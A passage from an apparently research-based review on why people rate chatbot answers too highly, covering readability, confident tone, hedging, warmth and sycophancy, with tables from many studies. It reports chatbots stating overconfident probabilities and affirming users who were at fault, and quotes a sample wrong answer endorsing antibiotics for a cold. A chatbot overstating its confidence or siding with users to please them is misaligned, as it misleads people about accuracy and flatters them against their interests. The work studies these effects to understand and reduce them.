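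The simpler version did better every time, and the milder version of the essays scored in between, at −0.17. In a fourth experiment, people also thought the author less intelligent when the font made the text hard to read.

The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. The paper gives p < .05 for the effect of complexity in the first two experiments, but the F values it prints correspond to p-values of about .09 and .06, and the third experiment's result is right at .05. The correlation between complexity and the rating in the first experiment, −0.24, does reach significance. The three results are more convincing together than any one alone because they point in the same direction. But this is a small body of evidence from students at one university, and it concerns how clever an author seems, not whether people believe what the author says.

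Smooth text may get too much credit, but making text harder to read is not a promising way to protect chatbot users. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments in which harder-to-read text made people more careful. For example, hard-to-read lettering reduced people's reliance on peripheral cues in a persuasive message, and a degraded font improved their logical reasoning. However, the best-known of these findings did not replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined an experiment on counterintuitive maths problems with 16 attempts to replicate it, and found that a hard-to-read font made no difference to how many problems people solved.

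### What counts as easy to read

Researchers who describe a chatbot's answer as "readable" may mean that it is grammatically smooth, with complete sentences that follow from one another; that it has a clear layout, with headings and lists; that it scores well on a readability formula; or that it leaves readers feeling they have understood. These qualities often, but not always, occur together.

The best-known formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of the sentences and the length of the words:

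Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and scores from 30 to 50 count as difficult. The correct answer about the cold has 22 words, 3 sentences and 32 syllables, and scores about 76. The wrong answer's main explanation is a single sentence: "When a cold lasts this long, your body is struggling to clear the infection, and an antibiotic takes over part of that work so that your immune system can recover." It has 30 words and 43 syllables, and scores about 55. By the formula it is much harder to read than the correct answer, although most adults would follow it easily. Replacing ", and" with a full stop raises the score to about 70. Shuffling the words would make the sentence unreadable without changing its score.

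The sentence also shows why felt understanding needs its own measure. Readers come away with a clear but false picture of how the antibiotic helps, in which it takes over some of a tired body's work. In *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, Michael Serra describes laboratory studies in which learners thought they understood material better when it seemed easy to process, even when this ease did not predict their test results. He questions whether such findings matter much in real classrooms. Unlike students, though, most people who read medical advice are never tested on it.

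These distinctions help explain a comparison that seems to contradict the idea that chatbots benefit from fluency. For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026), Burns, Bice and colleagues took 100 questions that physicians had answered on the telehealth website iCliniq and put them to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025. They also used a second formula, based on the same counts, to calculate the school grade a reader would need to have reached.

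| | Average words | Flesch Reading Ease | US school grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 193.5 | 51.9 | 9.2 |
| ChatGPT | 476.5 | 45.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemini | 889.1 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

The chatbots' answers were longer and, according to both formulas, harder to read. All three averages were above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials.

The difference in difficulty is less striking than the difference in length. ChatGPT and the physicians were six points of reading ease apart, the same gap that would come from making every sentence six words longer while keeping the same mix of words. The formulas also cannot separate plainer writing from simpler content. The physicians' first replies were often a series of questions about the patient's history, while the chatbots listed possible explanations, and "How long have you had the rash?" is easier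 to read than a list of skin diseases.

Burns and colleagues did not ask lay readers to rate the answers or check whether the answers were correct, so their scores can't show how difficulty affected ratings. The scores do show that when raters prefer a chatbot, the reason need not be short words and sentences. Layout and smoothness may matter more. The chatbots' answers were fairly formulaic, opening by acknowledging the person's situation and ending with a summary. This pattern makes it easy to anticipate what comes next, and the summary repeats claims the reader has just met. Repetition makes claims seem truer in illusory truth experiments, though those usually repeat single statements rather than the points of one answer.

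### When difficult language sounds expert

Difficult wording could also raise ratings, and Oppenheimer himself gives several reasons why it might. People with large vocabularies tend to do better on intelligence tests, so long words could be a sign of ability. Readers may assume that an author writes as simply as the subject allows, and conclude that a difficult text must contain deep ideas. They may also want to feel that their effort was worthwhile. Nath (2007), in *Expectation States*, proposed that formal, textbook-style words signal status and competence, and her pilot results pointed that way.

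*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Weisberg and colleagues, reports the classic experiment on technical language. Participants read short explanations of psychological findings, some of which were good and some of which merely restated the finding. Each explanation came in two versions, one of which included irrelevant neuroscience. People without expertise, unlike neuroscience experts, found the explanations more satisfying when the irrelevant neuroscience was included. The effect was especially strong for the bad explanations. The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so length could account for part of the effect.

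The two predictions are compatible if technical words do two things at once. Let s be the number of rating points a technical term adds by sounding expert, d the amount by which it lowers felt ease, and g the number of rating points that each unit of ease is worth. The total effect of the term is

s − d × g

Suppose s is 0.3 and g is 0.4. If a reader finds the text 0.5 points harder because of the term, the total is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and the rating rises. If a reader finds it one point harder, the total is 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = −0.1, and the rating falls. A single term like "immune system" in an otherwise smooth sentence makes the text only slightly harder to read and may sound knowledgeable, but a paragraph full of such terms may put the same reader off.

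Oppenheimer's data allow a rough check of the first part, s. If long words impress readers but also lower ratings by being hard to read, then holding difficulty constant should reveal a positive effect. In his first experiment, the correlation between complexity and the admission rating was −0.24. When he controlled for how difficult the students found the text, it shrank to −0.14 but stayed negative. In the Descartes experiment, the same control moved it from −0.30 to −0.24. Neither result suggests that long words impressed anyone. But the texts were application essays and a paragraph of philosophy, and a medical term from an adviser may carry more authority than a long synonym in an essay.

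In the health studies, ease of understanding explains lay ratings better than technical language does. Participants in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues found the AI answers clearly easier to understand than the doctors' and trusted them at least as much. The students who coded the Reddit answers for Ruben and colleagues found more structure in the chatbot's answers but equal amounts of medical jargon in both sets, so jargon can hardly explain why lay raters preferred the chatbot's. Cancer patients in the study by Bai and colleagues trusted GPT-4's treatment advice much less than the oncologists'. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's long responses made the important information hard to find. If so, this result also fits the explanation.

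The legal findings look more favourable to technical language. Schneiders and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers scored as harder to read than the lawyers' on the Lix formula, yet people were more willing to act on them. However, Lix counts long words whether or not they are legal terms, and "documentation" is no harder for most adults than "easement". The researchers did not ask participants how easy the answers felt, so participants may have found ChatGPT's answers easier to read despite the Lix scores.

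Existing comparisons therefore can't easily settle the dispute. If people prefer a text with a poor readability score, it may have felt easy anyway, as the fluency theory would predict, or it may have sounded expert, as the rival theory would predict. Researchers would need to ask raters both how easy an answer felt and how expert it sounded, and to vary technical terms and sentence structure independently.

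### Advice that sounds right

Advice can be easy to accept because of its content as well as its wording. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested how much such content matters compared with the adviser's identity. They showed 1,502 US adults written conversations in which a fictional patient received advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and randomly attributed it to a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data.

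One conversation was about diet and cholesterol, and another was about chest discomfort. Half the participants read intuitive advice, which was to eat less saturated fat and, for the chest discomfort, to go to the emergency room. The others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive. In the diet conversation, the advice was that full-fat dairy is fine if you cut down on carbohydrates. In the other, it was to treat the discomfort as acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

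| | Credibility (1 to 5) | Patient should follow it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Intuitiveness and source both had modest effects. Each accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. For whether the patient should follow the advice, intuitiveness accounted for 5% and the source for 1%. The advantage of intuitive over counterintuitive advice did not differ detectably between the three sources. The researchers preregistered their predictions about the source before collecting data, but not their prediction about intuitiveness.

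The result fits the illusory truth effect, since advice that people have heard many times should seem intuitive and true. Landrum, interviewed in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), instead called the result a clear example of confirmation bias. The experiment did not measure how easily participants processed the advice, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the doubt about the counterintuitive advice was also reasonable. Major heart-health guidelines recommend limiting saturated fat, so a participant who knew them had reason to distrust the advice about full-fat dairy. With chest discomfort, an unnecessary trip to the emergency room is far less harmful than an untreated heart attack. That could explain why the gap in credibility between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20 points).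 Landrum and colleagues suggest instead that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high.

The two versions recommended different things, so the difference in their ratings is not rating inflation. The researchers also intended all of the advice to be accurate. Landrum told Dolan that they studied how people evaluate health advice, not whether people can tell when it is wrong. Someone who expects a prescription for a bad cold would find "No" counterintuitive, and the experiment suggests that the answer would lose some credibility for that reason even if a nurse gave it.

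## Confident tone and expressed uncertainty

The confidence heuristic raises lay ratings of the wrong answer about the four-day cold. People who rely on this heuristic assume that an adviser who sounds sure knows more and is right more often than one who hesitates.

### When certainty carries information

The assumption is reasonable if advisers know how much they know and report it honestly. When a pharmacist is certain about one drug but wants to look up another, the customer learns something from the difference. Comparing two advisers is harder, because they must also mean the same thing when they sound equally confident.

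Suppose two advisers are each right on 70% of questions. Adviser A always claims to be 70% sure, and adviser B always claims to be 95% sure. Someone who takes both at their word expects 70 correct answers in 100 from A and 95 from B, and ranks B far ahead of an equally good adviser. Being a bit sceptical doesn't fix this. Say the person thinks advisers in general are right 60% of the time, and moves only two-fifths of the way from there to whatever an adviser claims. The estimates are then

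A: 60 + 0.4 × (70 − 60) = 64

B: 60 + 0.4 × (95 − 60) = 74

B still comes first, and would do so at any discount short of ignoring the claims altogether.

Seeing how the answers turned out can correct the ranking, but one outcome usually isn't enough. B has a 70% chance of getting a single question right, so a person who checks one answer will probably come away more impressed with B. The chance that B gets five questions right in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a person who checks five answers will probably find an error. Someone who asks a chatbot about one rash or one eviction has at most one answer to check, and often can't check even that.

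### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

In three experiments, Price and Stone gave college students a similar choice between two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise (*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, 2004). One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated: the stated confidence roughly matched how often the adviser was right. The other was overconfident, and students tended to prefer that one. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions students thought they had made. Sah, Moore and MacCoun note in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that students still took confidence as a sign of knowledge even when information about past accuracy should have raised doubts.

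Other experiments found that people punish misplaced confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In the first of their two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) summarises in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an uncertain one, but less credible when the witness had made a mistake about when a thief left the victim's room.

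In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the same participants believed the uncertain witness more.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether that speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then rely on that evidence instead. This skill seems to develop with age. In the experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults trusted informants less when the informants' confidence didn't match their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

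The mock jurors lost faith in a witness because the researchers revealed the witness's mistake. People rarely learn of mistakes in medical advice and other credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, so an overconfident chatbot may keep its credibility.

### When accuracy is hard to check

Sah and colleagues tested directly whether feedback explains the difference between the two sets of results. Participants estimated people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw a fictional adviser's estimate and the adviser's confidence in it, and could revise their own estimate. The confident advisers were on average 95% sure, and the hesitant ones 30%. For five photographs in a row, an adviser was either always right or always wrong. Participants had good reason to listen, because they earned lottery tickets for accuracy and knew that the advisers had seen full-body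 pictures.

In the first study, all 184 participants learned each person's real weight. They rated confident advisers who were always wrong as the least credible, as expected from the courtroom experiments. The second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. Some participants learned how accurate the adviser had been after each photograph, some never did, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket. Persuasiveness in the table is how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

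| | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility, free feedback, adviser right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Credibility, free feedback, adviser wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Credibility, no feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Persuasiveness, free feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Persuasiveness, no feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Persuasiveness, feedback for sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Bought feedback at least once | 35% | 53% |

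With free feedback, confidence made no significant difference to how persuasive the advisers were. Without it, confident advisers were more credible and much more persuasive, and whether they were right made no difference to either measure.

The participants who could buy feedback bought it 0.63 times on average when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was hesitant, although half the advisers of each kind were always wrong. Confidence therefore made bad advice more persuasive and made people less likely to discover that it was wrong. Feedback was expensive, given that a participant could earn at most two tickets per photograph, but checking a chatbot's legal advice with a solicitor is expensive too.

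Participants' credibility ratings did not match their behaviour, which also happened in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues. Participants rated a confident, accurate adviser much lower when they had no feedback (3.54) than when they knew the adviser was right (4.41), so they seem to have had reservations. But they followed the unverified adviser about as closely as the verified one (0.89 against 0.84).

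Advisers who care about their reputation have a reason to hide their doubts. In an economic model by Backus and Little (2018), incompetent experts are more likely not to know the answer, so admitting uncertainty makes an expert look incompetent. Checking the facts afterwards is never enough to make these experts admit that they don't know. Honesty becomes possible only when the model also accounts for how difficult the problem was. A client who knows that nobody could have answered a question has no reason to think less of an expert who admits not knowing the answer.

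### Doubt in a chatbot's wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found a similar effect with early language models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked raters to mark the errors. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive text. This is more serious than a raised overall score, because the raters were looking for mistakes.

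Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested the effect of an AI admitting doubt. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

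The exact phrase matters a great deal, as Steyvers and colleagues also found. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening words, including these:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
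| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between 52% and 68% could therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 68% is too large for that. People relied on "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, although it expresses no particular degree of confidence, so they seem to treat an answer without a hedge as fairly certain. The hedges at the top of the table express doubt twice, with "not sure" and "maybe", and milder wording might have reduced reliance less.

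A confident verdict is even more persuasive when it comes with reasons. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with different kinds of help. Some saw an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), such as one that began "Yes, the claim is true" and then cited Wikipedia. These participants judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right but only 35% when it was wrong. People without help judged 49% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong correctly, so wrong explanations made people less accurate. Some participants said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

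Si and colleagues also showed participants a case for each claim next to a case against it, instead of a single verdict. This reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but participants were no more accurate overall than people who just read the Wikipedia passages. Since the experiment varied reasons and verdicts together, it can't show how much of the effect came from tone.

### Overconfidence that spreads to users

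A language model can also state its confidence as a number. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested whether these numbers are accurate and how they affect people. They used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to generate yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. On a set of 2,000 questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 94%. The corresponding figures were 81% and 96% for OpenAI's o1, and 62% and 85% for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. People who answered questions from the same set were right 66% of the time and 70% confident.

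In a second experiment, 1,364 people each answered ten of these questions and stated their confidence. One group then saw the answer of one of the three models, and another saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. Participants could then revise both their answers and their confidence. The payment scheme rewarded them for reporting their confidence honestly. Sun and colleagues analyzed data from 1,161 of the participants.

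| | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model answer | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

The models' answers raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Compared with the group that saw no answer, overconfidence was 4.2 percentage points higher among those who saw the answer alone and 7.6 points higher among those who also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy.

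The models' confidence did contain useful information. When it was above 90%, they were right about 78% of the time, compared with about 51% otherwise, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. But most of the less confident answers still had a stated confidence of 80% to 90%, and few people would take "85%" to mean that an answer was no better than a guess. These less confident answers did not make participants more accurate, but they raised overconfidence by 13 points when the stated confidence was hidden and 16 points when it was shown.

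All three models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may not show the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The finding about people should apply better to newer models, since people would also have trouble recognising a new model's overconfidence. However, the questions were general-knowledge puzzles, and people may be slower to adopt a model's confidence when their health or home is at stake.

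### An official voice that slowed people down

An authoritative style doesn't always make people less careful. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain's *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2026) studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The women were not doctors, and most had a high-school education or less, but they had official training and an average of 15 years in the role.

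The women looked at mock-ups of WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same information in four styles. One style was neutral, one reported what most health workers in the area do, one told stories about a named colleague, and one used the health department's name and emblem and phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". The researchers made half the answers wrong and asked the women whether they would follow each one. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. Others involved situations where the official advice was hard to carry out, such as when a family resisted a hospital birth.

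| Style | Comparisons won (of 61) | Followed correct routine advice | Followed wrong routine advice | Followed wrong advice in difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| What most workers do | 36 | 86.7% | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| Colleague's story | 53 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 7.1% |

Across all four styles, the women followed 58.7% of the wrong routine advice. They followed only 9.1% of the wrong routine advice from the health department bot, which they liked least, and were no more likely to reject its correct advice. One woman said she already knew the right answer, but "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared."

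The percentages are based on few answers. Judging from the paper's other figures, 9.1% must be 1 of 11 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 41%. The contrast is more convincing when the difficult cases are added. The women then followed 2 of 25 wrong answers from the health department bot and 34 of 36 from the storytelling bot, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

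It is less clear that confident tone was responsible, because none of the sample answers expressed any doubt. They differed in apparent source and formality, although the health department bot also wrote "must" in places where the neutral one wrote "should". The women had been trained on official guidelines, so they could compare a claim about those guidelines with what they remembered. A story about a colleague who stopped counselling a reluctant family is harder to contradict, since it might well be true. A patient who has never seen a guideline might read official-sounding advice more carefully and still have nothing to compare it with.

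### The cost of hedging everything

A disclaimer added to every answer to counter overconfidence can't help people tell good advice from bad. In the study by Sah and colleagues, participants without feedback followed hesitant advisers less than confident ones, by about the same amount whether the advisers were right or wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Readers follow 90% of its unhedged answers and 50% of its hedged ones. The chatbot could hedge none of its answers, all of them, or only the 25 it is least sure of, 15 of which are wrong.

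| | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 18 |
| Hedges on every answer | 40 | 10 |
| Hedges on 25 doubtful answers | 68 | 12 |

Hedging every answer stops readers from following 8 wrong answers, but also 32 correct ones. Of the advice they still follow, 80% is correct, the same as before. Selective hedging stops them from following 6 wrong answers and only 4 correct ones.

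When expressed uncertainty leads readers to reject correct advice, the harm depends on what they do instead. Readers who check with a pharmacist lose some time, but those who were told to go to an emergency room and decide to wait could come to much greater harm. Readers may also stop noticing a disclaimer they see every time, so it would no longer protect them.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that when advisers make several predictions, people take variation in their confidence as a sign of expertise, so advisers can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. Reflective thinkers also rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. These findings fit the caregivers' mixed reactions to disclaimers in Huang's survey.

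This works only if the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. The models that Sun and colleagues tested could do this to some extent, even though their stated confidence was far too high. A chatbot that wrote "I'm not sure" whenever its stated confidence was 90% or lower would have hedged about a third of its answers, and about half of those would have been wrong.

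## Warmth, empathy and validation

The wrong answer about the four-day cold opens with sympathy. Readers who like the opening may think better of the advice, even though sympathy suggests only that an adviser means well, not that the adviser understands antibiotics.

### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists often describe impressions of other people along two dimensions, warmth (whether someone seems to mean well) and competence (whether they seem able to do what they set out to do). Fiske and colleagues (2002) used both in their stereotype content model of how people see social groups. Americans in their surveys tended to see elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. Advice is safest from someone with both qualities, since a kind pharmacist who confuses two drugs can do as much harm as a knowledgeable one who wants to get rid of old stock.

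These stereotypes suggest that people who seem warm don't automatically seem competent. Experiments have had mixed results. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, students' liking for a warm teacher also raised their ratings of his looks. But Judd and colleagues (2005) found that people who compared two groups tended to judge the warmer one less competent. Warmth might therefore help an answer more when people read it alone than when they see it next to a colder one. However, evaluators in Ayers and colleagues' study saw both answers together and rated the chatbot's higher for quality as well as empathy, although the answers also differed in content.

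### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration that a charming speaker can win good ratings for empty content is a 1973 study by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. They had coached him to fill the talk with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes. Fifty-five psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators heard the lecture or watched a recording. Most of their ratings were favourable, and most agreed that he had stimulated their thinking.

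The study had no comparison lecture, either with a duller speaker or with real content, so it can't show how much the actor's charm contributed to the ratings. His impressive fake credentials may also have raised them. Several of the questions were about delivery, such as whether he seemed interested in his subject, and "yes" is a fair answer to that for a good actor.

Later researchers varied delivery and content separately. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and found that a lively delivery affected ratings more than test scores, while the amount of content affected test scores more than ratings. That year, Marsh and Ware reanalysed earlier data and found that when students had an incentive to learn, lively delivery raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm. Peer and Babad showed the original film to new audiences in 2014. The new audiences also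 rated Fox favourably but, when asked, said they had learned little.

An audience can apparently enjoy a speaker without being fooled, so researchers should ask lay raters about accuracy separately from overall quality. But that may not be enough for chatbot advice. Fox's listeners could notice that they had learned nothing, whereas someone who reads the false claim that an antibiotic helps a tired immune system can think they have learned something. Fox was also more lively and funny than caring, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about warmth.

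### When an empathy score is deserved

Chatbots usually score higher than physicians for perceived empathy, and a high score is fair when the answer is kind. A warm answer can comfort someone frightened by a diagnosis, who may want that more than another fact. The score measures how caring the answer seems to the rater, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot feels anything or whether the answer helps the reader.

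Ratings of helpfulness are harder to interpret than ratings of accuracy. "I'm so sorry" can't make a claim about antibiotics more accurate, so any points it adds to an accuracy rating are inflation. But a rater may give a sympathetic answer an extra point for helpfulness because it was comforting, which is fair if comfort was part of what the person wanted. The extra point is inflation if the sympathy made the medical advice seem sounder.

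### Kindness without agreement

Warm answers often agree with the user, but they don't have to. Suppose the person with the cold is hoping to hear that the leftover antibiotics will help. These four replies combine tone and agreement in different ways:

| | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry, four days is miserable. Yes, start them today." | "I'm so sorry, four days is miserable. Antibiotics won't help with a cold, though." |
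| Neutral | "Yes. Start them today." | "No. Antibiotics don't help with a cold." |

If raters prefer a warm "yes" to a neutral "no", researchers can't tell whether they liked the sympathy or the permission. "Validation" can mean either. "It makes sense that you want this to be over" validates a feeling, while "it makes sense to take the pills" validates a plan and so makes a medical claim. A model that approves the plan because the user wants it to is sycophantic, even if its tone is cold.

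In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found that comfort and agreement vary almost independently in a chatbot's answers. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each of 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the answers for soothing (comfort, calming and reassurance about the person's worth) and endorsing (mainly agreement with the person's view of what happened or who was to blame). The correlation between the two scores was only 0.04.

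Both roles made the answers more soothing than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend role also increased endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations, but the therapist role reduced it by 0.10. A simple instruction can therefore make a chatbot's answers kinder and less likely to take the user's side.

### The same answers in a friendlier tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether warmth changes how often people accept a chatbot's answers. The study gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the answers were wrong. Half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional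 words and emojis, starting with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and each correct answer earned a bonus of £0.10.

The table shows how much the warm tone multiplied the odds of each outcome, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
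| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.1 | 1.1–3.9 | .030 |
| Accepted a right answer | 1.9 | 1.0–3.8 | .057 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.9–1.6 | .225 |

An odds ratio of 2.1 would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it was almost as large for right ones, and both estimates are imprecise. The results fit a general tendency to agree with a friendly chatbot better than a particular tendency to accept its mistakes. If so, warmth would have much the same effect as length did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, making people more likely to accept answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

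Warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy or on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Only seven participants mentioned tone when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw the tone as a drawback.

The manipulation was fairly weak, because the neutral chatbot already seemed friendly. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a cold chatbot might have produced a larger difference. The warm answers also had an extra opening and closing, which made them longer. Few people are emotionally invested in a question about plant species, so sympathy could affect someone worried about a symptom quite differently.

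Other research on warm chatbots has had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that warmth made people see less risk in using a chatbot but didn't make them more willing to accept one.

### Small talk before a mistake

A chatbot can also come to seem warm over a conversation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had participants chat with a sociable chatbot named Drew, which asked about their day and their favourite dish and said it liked Italian food. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, but the reported statistics imply they analysed data from only 102.

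| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All ratings used 7-point scales. The corrections didn't differ significantly in how much they reduced belief in the false claim, but participants trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. But they didn't measure credibility before the mistake, so self-correction may only have limited the damage.

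The experiment can't show whether the small talk made people believe the false claim, because everyone had the same kind of small talk. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who said they had opened up more to it also changed their beliefs more (r = 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. This suggests a bond helps when the chatbot itself delivers the correction, but people who open up to a chatbot may simply be more willing to believe what it tells them.

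One participant in the web-page group said Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". Another, whom Dr. Kerry had corrected, decided that Drew had been friendly to hide a lie. A warm adviser, like the confident witnesses in the courtroom experiments, may lose more trust when someone else exposes a mistake.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

The experiments in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) vary agreement and tone separately. In one, 804 participants considered a dispute adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault, and imagined being the person the readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

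Replies that took the person's side made participants feel 2.07 points more in the right on a 7-point scale and 1.34 points less willing to make amends. The warm style had no significant effect on either rating, alone or combined with agreement. If the style estimates were about as precise as the agreement estimates, the experiment could have missed a style effect of a few tenths of a point, but not one anywhere near two points.

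In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had modified either to take the user's side or not to. The chatbot's agreement made people feel 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends.

People also preferred the agreeable replies, rating their quality 9% higher in both experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). In the live chat, the difference was 0.46 points on a 7-point scale (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2026 paper, this preference persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for the style of the reply, so a friendly tone can't fully explain it.

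The higher quality ratings do not clearly show rating inflation, because the replies differed in substance. The agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A moral verdict from Reddit readers is also a weaker standard than a verified medical answer. The live chat had no verdict, and some participants may have been right about their conflict and received good support.

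Chatbots give sycophantic replies often enough for people's preference for them to matter. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts in which Reddit readers had found the poster at fault. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Newer models may do so less often.

### Endorsement that raters miss

Raters can only mark down unwarranted agreement if they notice it. To test whether they do, Chi and colleagues asked 94 US adults to judge 90 of the GPT-5.6 answers, with about three people rating each. Two clinically trained annotators had independently coded 60 of these answers for the same behaviours.

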